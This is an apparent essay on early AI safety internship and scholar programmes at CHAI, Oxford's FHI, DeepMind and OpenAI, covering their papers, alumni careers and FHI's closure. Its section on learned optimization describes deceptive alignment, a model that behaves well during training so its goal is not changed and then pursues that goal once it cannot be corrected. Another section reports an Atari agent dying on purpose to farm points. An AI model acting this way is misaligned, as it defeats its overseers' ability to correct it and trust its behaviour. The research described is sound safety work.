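| World | Instructions only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
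| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple trees, no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needing batteries, full instructions | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needing batteries, partial instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
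| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that was penalized for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that inferred human preferences found two apples in a basket among the apple trees, concluded that Alice wanted apples, and picked more.

The robot failed with the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so the vase being intact was no evidence of her preferences. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. It then had to consider histories in which she started at the purple door and could have broken the vase on her way, so it avoided the vase.

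The method also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. If it assumes too short a time, it can infer very little. If it assumes 100 steps and sees only two apples, it concludes that she must not want apples much, though it still learns what to avoid.

These results show that the idea can work, but the researchers gave the robot an exact model of how its world worked and a handwritten list of features. They also pointed out that the robot wouldn't infer a preference for things that humans didn't bring about. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the robot wouldn't infer this because no human put it there.

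*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the idea within about two years. Its version starts at the observed state and simulates backward in time, which avoids adding up every possible history. The paper concludes that such information can reduce the need for human supervision but can't completely replace it.

### Asking about behavior that hasn't happened

Siddharth Reddy worked on a related problem as an intern at DeepMind. A system can learn a person's preferences from ordinary situations and still get unusual ones wrong. Reddy and colleagues illustrated this with the trolley problem, where a driver can divert a train to hit fewer people. A user who cares only about the number of deaths and a user who objects to actively harming anyone will agree whenever one track is empty. To tell these users apart, the system has to ask about a case with people on both tracks and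 more of them straight ahead, and it has to make up such cases because they are rare.

The method has three steps:

1. The system collects data by acting at random and learns to predict what its actions will do.
2. It uses these predictions to invent sequences of behavior. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels.
3. An agent plans its actions using the learned labels as its reward.

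Most of the new work went into choosing which invented sequences to ask the user about. The system shows the user sequences on which the networks' predictions differ. It also shows sequences the networks score very highly, in case the agent has found a way to score well by doing something the user would hate. Other sequences show behavior unlike anything the user has seen before, or behavior the system predicts will be bad, which provides examples of dangerous behavior without the agent having to carry it out. A further setting keeps the sequences realistic enough for a person to understand.

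In new environments, the agents did at least twice as well as agents trained with older methods. In the navigation task, the system detected every unsafe state and its agent never entered one. The older methods detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

These are big differences, but the users were simulated. A real person would get tired, and might misread an invented video. The random behavior in the first step could also be dangerous outside a simulation, although the researchers suggested using safe expert demonstrations instead.

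### What a system is trained for and what it tries to do

The Research Scholars Programme's best-documented contribution to technical safety is a theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The Future of Humanity Institute lists it among the pieces its research scholars co-wrote, but doesn't say which of the five authors were scholars.

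The central distinction is between what training selects a system for and what the system itself tries to achieve, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. Most neural networks at the time were probably similar, in that training had shaped them to do something useful without their pursuing any goal. But a network could also learn to search through possible plans and choose the one that scores best by its own standard. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because it is an optimizer one level below the training process. They called its standard the mesa-objective and the one used in training the base objective.

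The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective even when training seems to go perfectly. Suppose that programmers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may skillfully find its way to a red object instead of a door. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what people want, and Amodei's boat-racing agent is an example of failure there.

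Hubinger and colleagues also used a small model to suggest when mesa-optimizers are likely to appear. They measured optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each needing its own behavior. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself, and has to divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

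(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. To take some invented numbers, let P be 1,000, and suppose that a network capable of 10 bits of search costs 200 to build. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without the search and 90 with it, so the search isn't worth building. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without it and 18 with it. Varied environments therefore favor networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model, and one of its weaknesses is that real situations have a lot in common.

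The researchers worried most about deceptive alignment. A system that understands it is in training could behave as its trainers want so that they don't change its goal, then pursue that goal once they can no longer correct it. The researchers didn't think the systems of 2019 contained dangerous mesa-optimizers.

Daniel Filan, an adviser for CHAI's first internship, questioned Hubinger about the paper on the podcast AXRP (2021). He pointed out that training selects mostly on behavior and that researchers knew very little about the insides of neural networks, so it might be easier to define an optimizer by what it does. Hubinger replied that researchers can't tell the agent that wants doors from the one that wants red things by their behavior in training. He said that to predict what the agents will do later, researchers need to know what sort of internal workings training tends to produce.

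Filan also asked why developers couldn't just train a system in the conditions where they would use it. Hubinger answered that conditions always change, even if only the date is different, and that some mistakes might be too serious to correct afterward.

I think Hubinger's answers are good reasons to care about the internals, but they don't make the theory easy to test. The paper itself acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. Experiments came later, and in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), Hubinger discussed work at Anthropic in which researchers deliberately built misaligned models to learn how misalignment arises and whether they could remove it. The episode also covered whether these models are a proper test of deceptive alignment, so five years after the paper, the concept was still guiding research and people were still arguing over how to study it.

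MIRI had at least as much to do with the paper as FHI. It supported the research, and Scott Garrabrant, a co-author, had been one of MIRI's advisers for the first Berkeley internship. In *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, a 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Hubinger recalled that he was a programming intern at MIRI as an undergraduate and joined its Summer Fellows program, where people were already discussing "optimization daemons," an earlier name for much the same worry. The work began when he and some other participants decided to look into it. The project didn't start in Oxford, but at least one author presumably did some of the writing there, since FHI's list covers work that scholars did while on its program.

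### An intern's extension of a mentor's idea

The paper led to Hubinger's internship at OpenAI. Paul Christiano talked with him about it and invited him to apply, and after graduating Hubinger did theoretical research with Christiano there. One result was a long post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Its source files, in evhub's *relaxed-adversarial-training* (2019), date from September 2019.

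The post is about systems that behave well almost all the time but do something unacceptable in a rare situation. Developers can try to catch this with adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, looks for inputs that make the first one misbehave, and training then penalizes the misbehavior. But nobody can construct every input in advance, since some depend on future events. Christiano had suggested that the adversary should only have to describe a kind of situation, and an overseer would judge whether the system would misbehave in it.

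Hubinger tried to make this more precise. Christiano's version needed rules about which descriptions the adversary could use, because it would be unfair to penalize a system for its behavior in an absurd situation. Hubinger proposed having the overseer estimate both how likely each situation is and how likely the system is to misbehave in it. Far-fetched descriptions would then count for little, so the rules would not be needed.

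Hubinger spent much of the post on ways the scheme could fail. The overseer would be a strengthened version of the system it examined, so developers would need some way to stop both from going wrong together. The overseer would also need good tools for seeing what happens inside a neural network, which nobody had in 2019. The post was a fairly speculative research plan, and Hubinger didn't train a system this way.

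### Papers by people whose positions are unclear

Three other papers might belong with the ones above, but an affiliation often doesn't show what someone's job was.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is the paper most likely to have come from an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). It lists William Saunders and Girish Sastry only as members of the University of Oxford. FHI helped fund the work, which also fits the projects described in FHI's later call for interns, but this doesn't confirm that either of them was an intern.

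Saunders and Sastry wanted an agent to learn Atari games without ever making certain mistakes. For about four hours, they watched every frame and blocked forbidden moves, and then a neural network trained on their decisions took over. The method prevented every forbidden outcome in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but an early version failed badly. The agent had found that dying at the right moment let it replay an easy level for more points, and after 16 million frames it discovered a way of dying that the network didn't recognize.

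The researchers were frank about the cost. The time a person needs is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of forbidden actions the network needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each of those examples. In Pong this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. With an agent that already avoided most mistakes, ρ would be about 100,000, and the same job would take 110 days. A safer agent would therefore be much more expensive to supervise, because a person would have to wait so long for it to do something wrong.

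Stephanie Lin, the first author of *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), is harder to place. The paper again lists her affiliation only as the University of Oxford, and it isn't on FHI's list of work by research scholars. It introduced a test of 817 questions about which people often hold false beliefs, in 38 categories such as health and law. The authors suspected that language models trained to imitate human writing would repeat these beliefs, and that larger models would do so more because they imitate better. For instance, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck.

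The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Counting "no comment" as truthful raised the model's score, and only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. The authors had written many of the questions by trying them on GPT-3 and discarding those it always got right, which lowered its score. But other models showed the same pattern, even though the questions hadn't been filtered against them. When the authors changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so odd phrasing probably wasn't the problem.

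These scores are history now. Models released soon after the first tests already did better, and they say nothing about the models of 2026.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), by Adam Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, lists Gleave under both Berkeley and DeepMind but doesn't describe the DeepMind work as an internship. He was also the doctoral student who mentored interns at CHAI, so he was not a newcomer by then.

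His paper deals with how to check a reward function that a system has learned from people. Researchers usually trained an agent on it and watched what the agent did. But suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, and the system has learned A, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and looks fine, until A becomes unreachable and it heads for C, the worst option. Gleave and colleagues compared the reward functions directly. They first removed differences that never affect the best behavior, such as bonuses that cancel out over a whole path. They then calculated a distance

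D = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

where ρ here is the correlation between the two adjusted functions. The distance is 0 if the functions are equivalent and 1 if they are exactly opposed. Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits how much a user can lose when an agent follows the learned function instead of the true one, provided that the comparison covers the situations the agent will meet.

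*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) later criticized the method because it can test a learned function on events unlike any in its training data, where the function's values are inaccurate. Researchers still kept using the method as a reference point, for example in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

### What else the research scholars produced

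Much of FHI's list isn't about AI, so these papers could easily give readers the wrong idea of the Oxford program. One paper is titled "Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?" Some of the AI pieces were much smaller than a full paper, including two forum posts by Lukas Finnveden. One was about extrapolating the performance of GPT models, and the other had "Outer Aligned" in its title, a term from the 2019 paper on learned optimization.

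A good deal of the scholars' work wasn't research, and counting papers would miss nearly all of it. The Future of Humanity Institute was also proud of EpidemicForecasting.org, a project that combined models of COVID-19 with human forecasts and advised governments, and of Foretold.io, a free forecasting platform. Scholars advised the Czech and UK governments on the pandemic and the Mexican government on its AI strategy. One joined the British Standards Institute.

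### Who had the idea

Most of these papers make it hard to tell what the newcomer contributed. Hubinger's post is the clearest, because he credited the starting framework to Christiano and then described his own changes. For the paper on learned optimization, Hubinger and colleagues noted that the first four authors contributed equally and appear in alphabetical order, so none of the four was the sole leader, but people at MIRI were already discussing the concern it addresses.

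"Equal contribution" on the CHAI paper means that Krasheninnikov did as much as Shah, but it doesn't show who first thought of the vase. CHAI wrote that its early interns could pursue their "own research project" with a doctoral student as mentor, which might suggest that the idea was the intern's. But a mentor can propose a project that then becomes the intern's own. CHAI didn't mention who chose the 2020 interns' topics in its notice about them either.

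Reddy was the first author of the DeepMind paper, but learning rewards from human feedback was Jan Leike's main research topic, and two of the other authors were at Berkeley with Reddy. I suspect that mentors usually supplied the problem and newcomers did much of the work of solving it. CHAI came to describe its internship the same way.

Some of this work might have happened without the programmes. Reddy was already at Berkeley, and would probably have published something similar or equally good without DeepMind. The paper on learned optimization began at MIRI, so FHI can't have prompted it. CHAI is somewhat more likely to have made a difference, because Krasheninnikov and Alexander came from other universities and may not have had anyone there to work with on this problem. Even so, Shah might have written the paper with someone else.

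Papers also leave out the projects that failed. An intern may have learned a lot from three months on a bad idea without publishing anything, while another may have got their name on a paper by doing a little work on a nearly finished project. Measuring what the programs added would require comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and none of the four hosts seems to have published such a comparison.

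## Where participants went, from rosters and career records

Several people who came through these programs now lead research teams or whole organizations, but almost any program with a few dozen alumni can point to someone successful. Tracing everyone on a full list of participants is fairer. The hosts published three usable lists, covering 35 people in total. CHAI named nine interns from 2017 and 2018, and welcomed sixteen interns and collaborators in 2021. The Future of Humanity Institute announced what most of the ten scholars leaving the RSP in autumn 2020 would do next.

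### Thirty-five people

CHAI's *Our People*, a page of short biographies, covers all but three of CHAI's 25 participants, but many entries date from the internship. The page still lists Beth Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI, a job she left years ago. It lists Erik Jenner twice, as a current doctoral student and as a former intern still doing a master's degree. For most people, more recent information is available only on their own website or a later employer's page.

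In the table below, a "next step" is the first job or degree after the program, or the doctorate the person was already doing. Some are plans that people announced in advance. "Outside the field" means work unrelated to AI or the programs' other subjects.

| Destination | CHAI 2017/18: next step | Present post | CHAI 2021: next step | Present post | RSP 2020: next step | Present post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
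| Companies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Nonprofits | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the field | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 |

The next step is known for 25 of the 35 participants, and 19 of those 25 went to or stayed at a university. Present posts are confirmed for only nine, though a more patient search would probably find many of the other 26.

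The first group is the easiest to follow because it is small and its members have had longest to build a public career.

| Intern, 2017/18 | Next step | Latest known post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beth Barnes | DeepMind | Founder and CEO of METR |
| Chris Cundy | PhD at Stanford | FAR.AI |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | More work at CHAI during a master's at Amsterdam | PhD student at Cambridge |
| Aaron Tucker | Summer fellowship at Oxford, then a PhD at Cornell | FAR.AI, possibly no longer |
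| Alex Turner | PhD at Oregon State | Google DeepMind |
| Matthew Rahtz | DeepMind | DeepMind, from an undated biography |
| Steven Wang | Research engineer at CHAI | Master's at ETH Zurich, finished in 2023 |
| James Drain | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jordan Alexander | Unknown | Unknown |

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does AI safety research. Tucker is counted as unknown in the first table because FAR.AI's July 2026 online staff list, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, includes Cundy but not Tucker.

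In the 2021 group, Neel Nanda went to the AI company Anthropic, and Michelle Li spent two years at the self-driving car company Waymo, working partly on reward learning. Pavel Czempin started a PhD at the University of Southern California and returned to CHAI for another internship. Jenner began a PhD at Berkeley in 2022, and Li began one there in 2024. Joe Benton planned a PhD at Oxford, and four others were already doctoral students and presumably continued their studies. Rafael Albert, the only person listed as "outside the field", planned to intern as a trader at Jane Street before graduate study in machine learning, so he may have been outside it for only a few months.

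CHAI does not say what the other six did afterwards. Two of them, Yawen Duan and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, co-authored conference papers that Russell listed in 2023. They may have kept working with CHAI for some time, or the papers may have taken two years to appear.

Two of the ten departing research scholars didn't want to make their plans public. Five others were staying in Oxford, three of them in jobs at FHI, which has since closed. Of the remaining three, one left for a policy job in Washington and another for a master's in economics at the London School of Economics. The third, Ozzie Gooen, had a $200,000 grant to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit.

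CHAI has kept better track of its doctoral students than of its interns. In the reports for 2022 and 2023, Russell named destinations for ten people finishing PhDs or postdocs. Six went to universities, three to companies and one to a nonprofit. The ten had supervised interns or shared an office with them, and some were soon in a position to hire.

### How some of the careers ran

Barnes moved between organizations faster than most. She studied computer science at Cambridge, where she co-founded a student society about the long-run future. In CHAI's first cohort, she worked on algorithms that use people's behavior, or the rewards they write down, to infer what they want. She then became research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked there to help forecast progress using scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as they grow.

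At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which systems argue against each other before a human judge, and checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release. In a podcast interview, Daniel Filan, an adviser in the first CHAI round, introduced her as METR's co-founder and head of research (Filan, 2024, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*).

CHAI was her first step in this sequence, but she was already helping one of the hosts, since MIRI had given out her email address for applications to the same round. She might well have reached DeepMind without the internship.

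Nanda is a better example of someone who could have gone elsewhere. On his website, he mentions internships at two trading firms, Jane Street and Jump Trading, before his year at three safety groups, where he worked with Michael Cohen at FHI, Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind and Filan at CHAI. His first job was with Chris Olah at Anthropic, trying to work out what happens inside language models.

After a period of independent research, Neel Nanda was about to join DeepMind's interpretability team when his AXRP interview came out in February 2023. According to MATS's page on him, he now leads mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, at DeepMind. He has mentored about 50 people. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours thought seven of them were doing important work at leading AI companies and several more had important roles in government or regulation.

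A contact from Tucker's internship mattered much later in Tucker's career. As an intern, Tucker wrote a workshop paper on inverse reinforcement learning for video games with Russell and Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student. Gleave went on to co-found FAR.AI. By Tucker's account, Tucker finished a PhD at Cornell on learning from people's preferences, joined FAR.AI, and co-wrote another paper with Gleave in 2025. FAR.AI also hired Cundy, who had been at CHAI in the same period. Gleave knew CHAI's interns, which gave FAR.AI an unusually good idea of whom it was hiring.

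Four of the 20 current doctoral students CHAI lists (Jenner, Li, Johannes Treutlein and Julian Yocum) are former interns. For them the internship worked as a long trial for a PhD place, which is roughly how CHAI advertised it. Jenner has since helped supervise an intern. Krasheninnikov worked at CHAI during and after his master's degree, spent a year on robotics and reinforcement learning at Sony AI in Zurich, and then started a safety PhD at Cambridge. One of his advisers, David Krueger, had been a DeepMind intern in 2018.

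The Oxford scholars went in more directions. Ashwin Acharya left to become a research analyst at what FHI called the "Centre for the Study of Emerging Technology," almost certainly Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises on policy. The RSP had given him up to two years of research but no degree, and he also planned to study part-time at Georgetown for a master's in security studies, the usual credential for a policy career.

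Cassidy Nelson stayed in biosecurity. By the time she finished as a scholar, she was acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology research team and was completing an Oxford DPhil in mathematical ecology. Chris van Merwijk moved to FHI's AI safety team. He co-wrote the paper on learned optimization, so his name on the list of leavers confirms that at least one of its co-authors was a research scholar.

Max Daniel, who had helped direct the 2019 summer fellowship, became project manager for the RSP. Positions like his, van Merwijk's and Nelson's were real jobs, but they are weak evidence that the RSP led to work outside FHI, because FHI was hiring people it had spent up to two years getting to know.

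### What happened to company interns

No complete list of the companies' safety interns exists, so nobody can work out what share stayed in the field. Nanda is the clearest confirmed case of a DeepMind intern whom the company later hired for safety work, though he worked at Anthropic and independently in between. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. Siddharth Reddy's later career is not confirmed.

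Gleave also worked at DeepMind with Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving during his PhD, according to Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. He then founded his own organization.

OpenAI hired all of its autumn 2018 Fellows, the only company group whose outcomes are completely known, but the Fellows program wasn't a safety program. Names from papers can't replace the missing rosters, because an intern who published nothing and left AI would be the hardest to find.

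### Would they have gone there anyway?

Most of the people whose careers are known did well, and eight of the nine whose current jobs are confirmed work on AI safety or something close to it. The ninth, Rahtz, may too, but the biography doesn't specify a team. This doesn't show that the programs led them to these jobs.

To see why, suppose that 80% of a program's participants end up in the field, compared with 30% of the applicants it rejected. The program seems to have raised the share by 50 percentage points. But selectors look for motivated people with good research skills, who were more likely to enter the field from the start. In general,

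observed difference = effect of the program + selection gap,

where the selection gap is how far the two groups would have differed if nobody had taken part. If 70% of the participants would have entered the field anyway, the gap is 70 − 30 = 40 points and the program's real effect is only 10. For a cohort of ten, that is one extra person.

The gap could easily be this large. The RSP accepted 4% to 6% of its applicants, and people that strong usually have other options. The 2021 CHAI group had also shown a good deal of interest in AI safety before they arrived. Going by their biographies, four of the sixteen had helped run local effective altruism groups, in Hong Kong, Aachen, Zurich and at Yale, and a fifth, Jenner, already wanted to use his career to make AI go well. Joar Skalse, a collaborator that year, had co-written the 2019 paper on learned optimization, and FHI was paying for his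 doctorate, so CHAI didn't introduce him to the subject, though it may have improved his research.

For some of the others, the alternative to research was probably finance. Nanda and Benton had both interned at Jane Street before CHAI, and Albert was due there afterward. A summer of research might change the direction of someone headed for finance, and Nanda's account suggests that his year of internships changed his. He is the only one of the three whose later career is confirmed, so we can't tell from this group how often this happens.

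Missing data makes the problem worse. Most of the confirmed posts come from the websites of safety organizations, such as CHAI, METR and FAR.AI, where a former intern who now works outside the field would have no reason to appear. The share of the whole group working on safety could be anywhere from 23% (8 of 35), if none of the 26 people with unknown posts does, to 100%, if all of them and Rahtz do. The true share is probably in the upper half of that range, given how many went on to relevant PhDs or jobs, but the lists alone can't narrow it down.

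Overlap between programs makes it harder to credit any one of them. Nanda interned at three of the four hosts within about a year, and 80,000 Hours had helped him find the first internship. *Chris Cundy*, a profile on FAR.AI's website, mentions Cundy's work at both CHAI and FHI. FAR.AI's profile *Aaron Tucker* also records a summer 2019 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI. Adding up every host's successful alumni would count some people more than once.

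Turner is hard to assign for a different reason. He interned at CHAI during his doctorate at Oregon State, returned as a research fellow from 2022 to 2023, and then joined Google DeepMind, where MATS lists him as a research scientist. The fellowship came immediately before that job, but the internship was several years earlier, with the rest of his PhD in between.

### How Oxford tried to measure the effect

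FHI knew about the counterfactual problem, meaning the difficulty of finding out what people would have done without the program. In 2020 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the RSP's director, described several ways in which its managers were trying to measure its impact:

- They looked at what scholars did after leaving. At first this meant only the next job or degree, but he expected to check again a few years later.
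- They asked scholars how useful the RSP had been, where its value lay, and what they guessed they would otherwise have done.
- They compared scholars with some people who had narrowly not joined.
- They considered whether work that scholars did on the program was directly useful.
- They formed their own view of whether, and how much, they had helped each person.

Cotton-Barratt said they were still working out how to do this. The comparison with people who narrowly missed joining is the most promising part because it directly addresses the selection gap. People just above and just below the cutoff for an offer should be about equally able and motivated, so if their careers differ a lot on average, the program is a plausible reason.

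It would still have been hard to learn much from so few people. Suppose nine of ten scholars entered the field, but only five of ten applicants who narrowly missed selection did. Even if the program made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. Smaller effects would be impossible to detect with a single cohort.

The near misses might also be a flawed comparison group. Cotton-Barratt included people who had failed to join "for one reason or another," which could cover those who turned FHI down for a better offer. Some near misses probably joined another program, and comparing RSP participants with them would measure how much more the RSP helped than that program did. That is useful to an applicant choosing between two offers, but it could make the RSP look worthless even if both programs helped.

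The other methods have more obvious limits. Scholars had to guess what they would have done without the programme, and managers were judging their own work. Asking whether the research was directly useful avoids both problems, but leaves out the benefit to a scholar who spent two years learning and did important work afterward.

Cotton-Barratt had no plans to publish the results. He liked the idea of releasing aggregate figures once there were more data, but hadn't worked out whether these could protect people's privacy and still be informative. No such figures seem to have appeared. The announcement about the ten leavers covers only the first stage of his first method.

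### The later dataset of fellowship alumni

Christopher Clay later made a much larger attempt to trace people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers the careers of 647 participants and alumni from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. The largest groups came from MATS, with 218 people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 118. The dataset doesn't cover CHAI's internship, the RSP or the internships at DeepMind and OpenAI, but some early participants may be in it because they also attended one of the nine fellowships. Tucker, for instance, could be among the governance fellows because of that summer in Oxford.

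Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay called this a rough indication because it relied partly on AI tools to extract the data and partly on quick personal judgments, without a formal definition of working in AI safety. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high.

Clay also included only people who had listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has left the field has less reason to list a few months spent in it, so the true share who stayed may well be lower. For example, if the dataset covered half of all alumni and 80% of that half stayed, the share of all alumni who stayed could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

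The overlap figures are more reliable because they depend on what people listed, not on a judgment about their jobs. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so 13 must have done both. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, since these programs were supposed to lead to jobs. A commenter replied that some people may need six months to change careers instead of three. Nanda's year of three internships fits that explanation.

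Clay counted about 30 alumni, or 4.5%, who worked at leading AI companies but outside their safety teams. One reader argued that this could matter a great deal to a program's overall effect if the program helped people join companies that were creating the risks. The same concern applies to OpenAI's early Fellows, who joined a company where much of the work aimed to make AI more capable.

Clay hoped someone would use the data to estimate how many people would have entered AI safety without a given fellowship, and reported that several fellowship leaders badly wanted that number. The estimate can't be made from this dataset because it contains only people who got in. Only the programs know who narrowly missed a place.

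## How the Oxford route ended, from documents and former staff

The Research Scholars Programme (RSP) stopped taking new scholars about three years before FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The last applications were due in September 2020, and the last cohort was scheduled to start in April 2021. Between then and the closure, FHI had money for more scholars and tried to recruit them, but it couldn't employ anyone without the university's consent.

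Nearly all the detailed accounts come from people who worked at FHI. The university has published only a short statement, and nobody from the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, seems to have given the faculty's side publicly. The order of events is still fairly clear, but the reasons for them are much less clear.

### The freeze on hiring

FHI's closing notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, dates the faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising to 2020 without giving a month. Sandberg also gives 2020. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, puts the freeze in late 2020 and reports that it shocked FHI's staff. A former employee who posts on the EA Forum as jtm got a job offer from FHI in late 2020 and thinks the institute lost its ability to hire in early 2021. These dates are compatible,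 since staff may have noticed the freeze only when they next tried to recruit.

People who already had offers could apparently still start. jtm joined in October 2021, most of a year after the offer. FHI had planned to interview the RSP's third cohort in early October 2020, so those offers probably went out just before the freeze, which would explain why new scholars were due to arrive in April 2021. According to Ough, the freeze was occasionally eased after negotiation, but there is no sign that FHI ever got an exception for another group of scholars.

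The RSP wanted to recruit a new cohort in January 2021 but couldn't, jtm recalls. This was most likely the fourth cohort, and the attempt probably failed before FHI advertised anything.

Donors were still willing to fund the program. In 2022 or later, jtm pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant for the RSP in April 2021 and that the program still couldn't bring in new scholars. The grant is hard to identify because jtm doesn't give the amount. Open Philanthropy's two grants for future scholars, worth £1,298,023, date from May 2020, before the freeze, and could have paid for the third cohort. The comment more likely refers to the later $3.1 million for FHI's early-career programs. Either way, no research scholar seems to have joined after the spring of 2021.

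### Why more money did not help

Research scholars were university employees on ordinary contracts. FHI could choose them and a donor could pay for them, but only the university could employ them. To hire a scholar with grant money, FHI needed the university to accept the grant, and the faculty to release the money into an account FHI could use and to allow the appointment. If either refused at any of these steps, FHI could not hire the scholar, however large the grant was.

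The process was slow even when everyone agreed. One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford," equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, that is what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the donor and the university had both approved it.

FHI sometimes gave up on its plans. Jan Kulveit led a COVID-19 forecasting project there during the first wave of the pandemic, and wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A donor offered to fund this, but Ough reports that the university would have found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit would have spent it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

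The largest sum left over came from Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million award of 2018, then the biggest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg writes, without giving a figure, that a large part of it went unspent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and then because the faculty stopped hiring. Some of the award had always depended on whether FHI could hire people, so part of the unspent money may never have left the donor. Each unspent £1 million would have paid for about six scholars for two years, at the roughly £81,000 per scholar per year implied by the 2020 grants.

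FHI's AI governance team, by then the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Newcomers could still join the centre through its fellowships, but the RSP stayed at Oxford and never recruited again.

### From the resignation to the closure

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the RSP's director, resigned from FHI in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Nick Bostrom and shared it with staff and some of the institute's allies. jtm quotes a resignation letter from that month, almost certainly the same one, in which a senior staff member blamed the "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty" for FHI's inability to hire or raise money. The letter then reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meant but "set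 us back administratively by about a year."

In early 2022 the faculty formally reviewed FHI. jtm never heard the outcome. In a comment under *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone the reviewers had consulted about FHI's place in Oxford described its relationship with the faculty and university as "already highly dysfunctional" by then. The commenter could be one of the former staff who have given accounts elsewhere, so the comment may not be independent evidence.

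Meanwhile FHI was losing staff. It had told RSP applicants that the best thing about the programme was the company of other researchers, and by 2022 it could offer much less of that. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022, when FHI had about as many staff as in 2017. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours, and by autumn the seminars were tailing off. jtm had gone part-time after only a few months and later resigned, citing a lack of management, support and strategy.

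Looking for a way out, senior staff discussed having a chief executive run the institute while Bostrom directed its research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and moving to the Faculty of Physics. None of these happened. Ough reports that staff valued the connection with Oxford too much to leave, and that they suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics. The article gives no evidence for that suspicion.

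In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. FHI had preferred short contracts for its own reasons, and they allowed the faculty to close the institute without dismissing anyone. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, found out in March 2024 when a university IT worker asked him to return his computer. FHI closed in April 2024.

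### Scholars and students who were still there

Few research scholars can have lost their jobs at the very end, because two-year contracts that began in April 2021 would have run out in spring 2023, several months before the faculty's announcement. Scholars who had moved into other jobs at FHI, as three of the ten who left the program in 2020 did, were at greater risk if they had stayed that long. Sandberg most regrets the loss of the junior researchers, but describes it as a gradual result of the freeze, which meant people could not stay at FHI after their terms ended.

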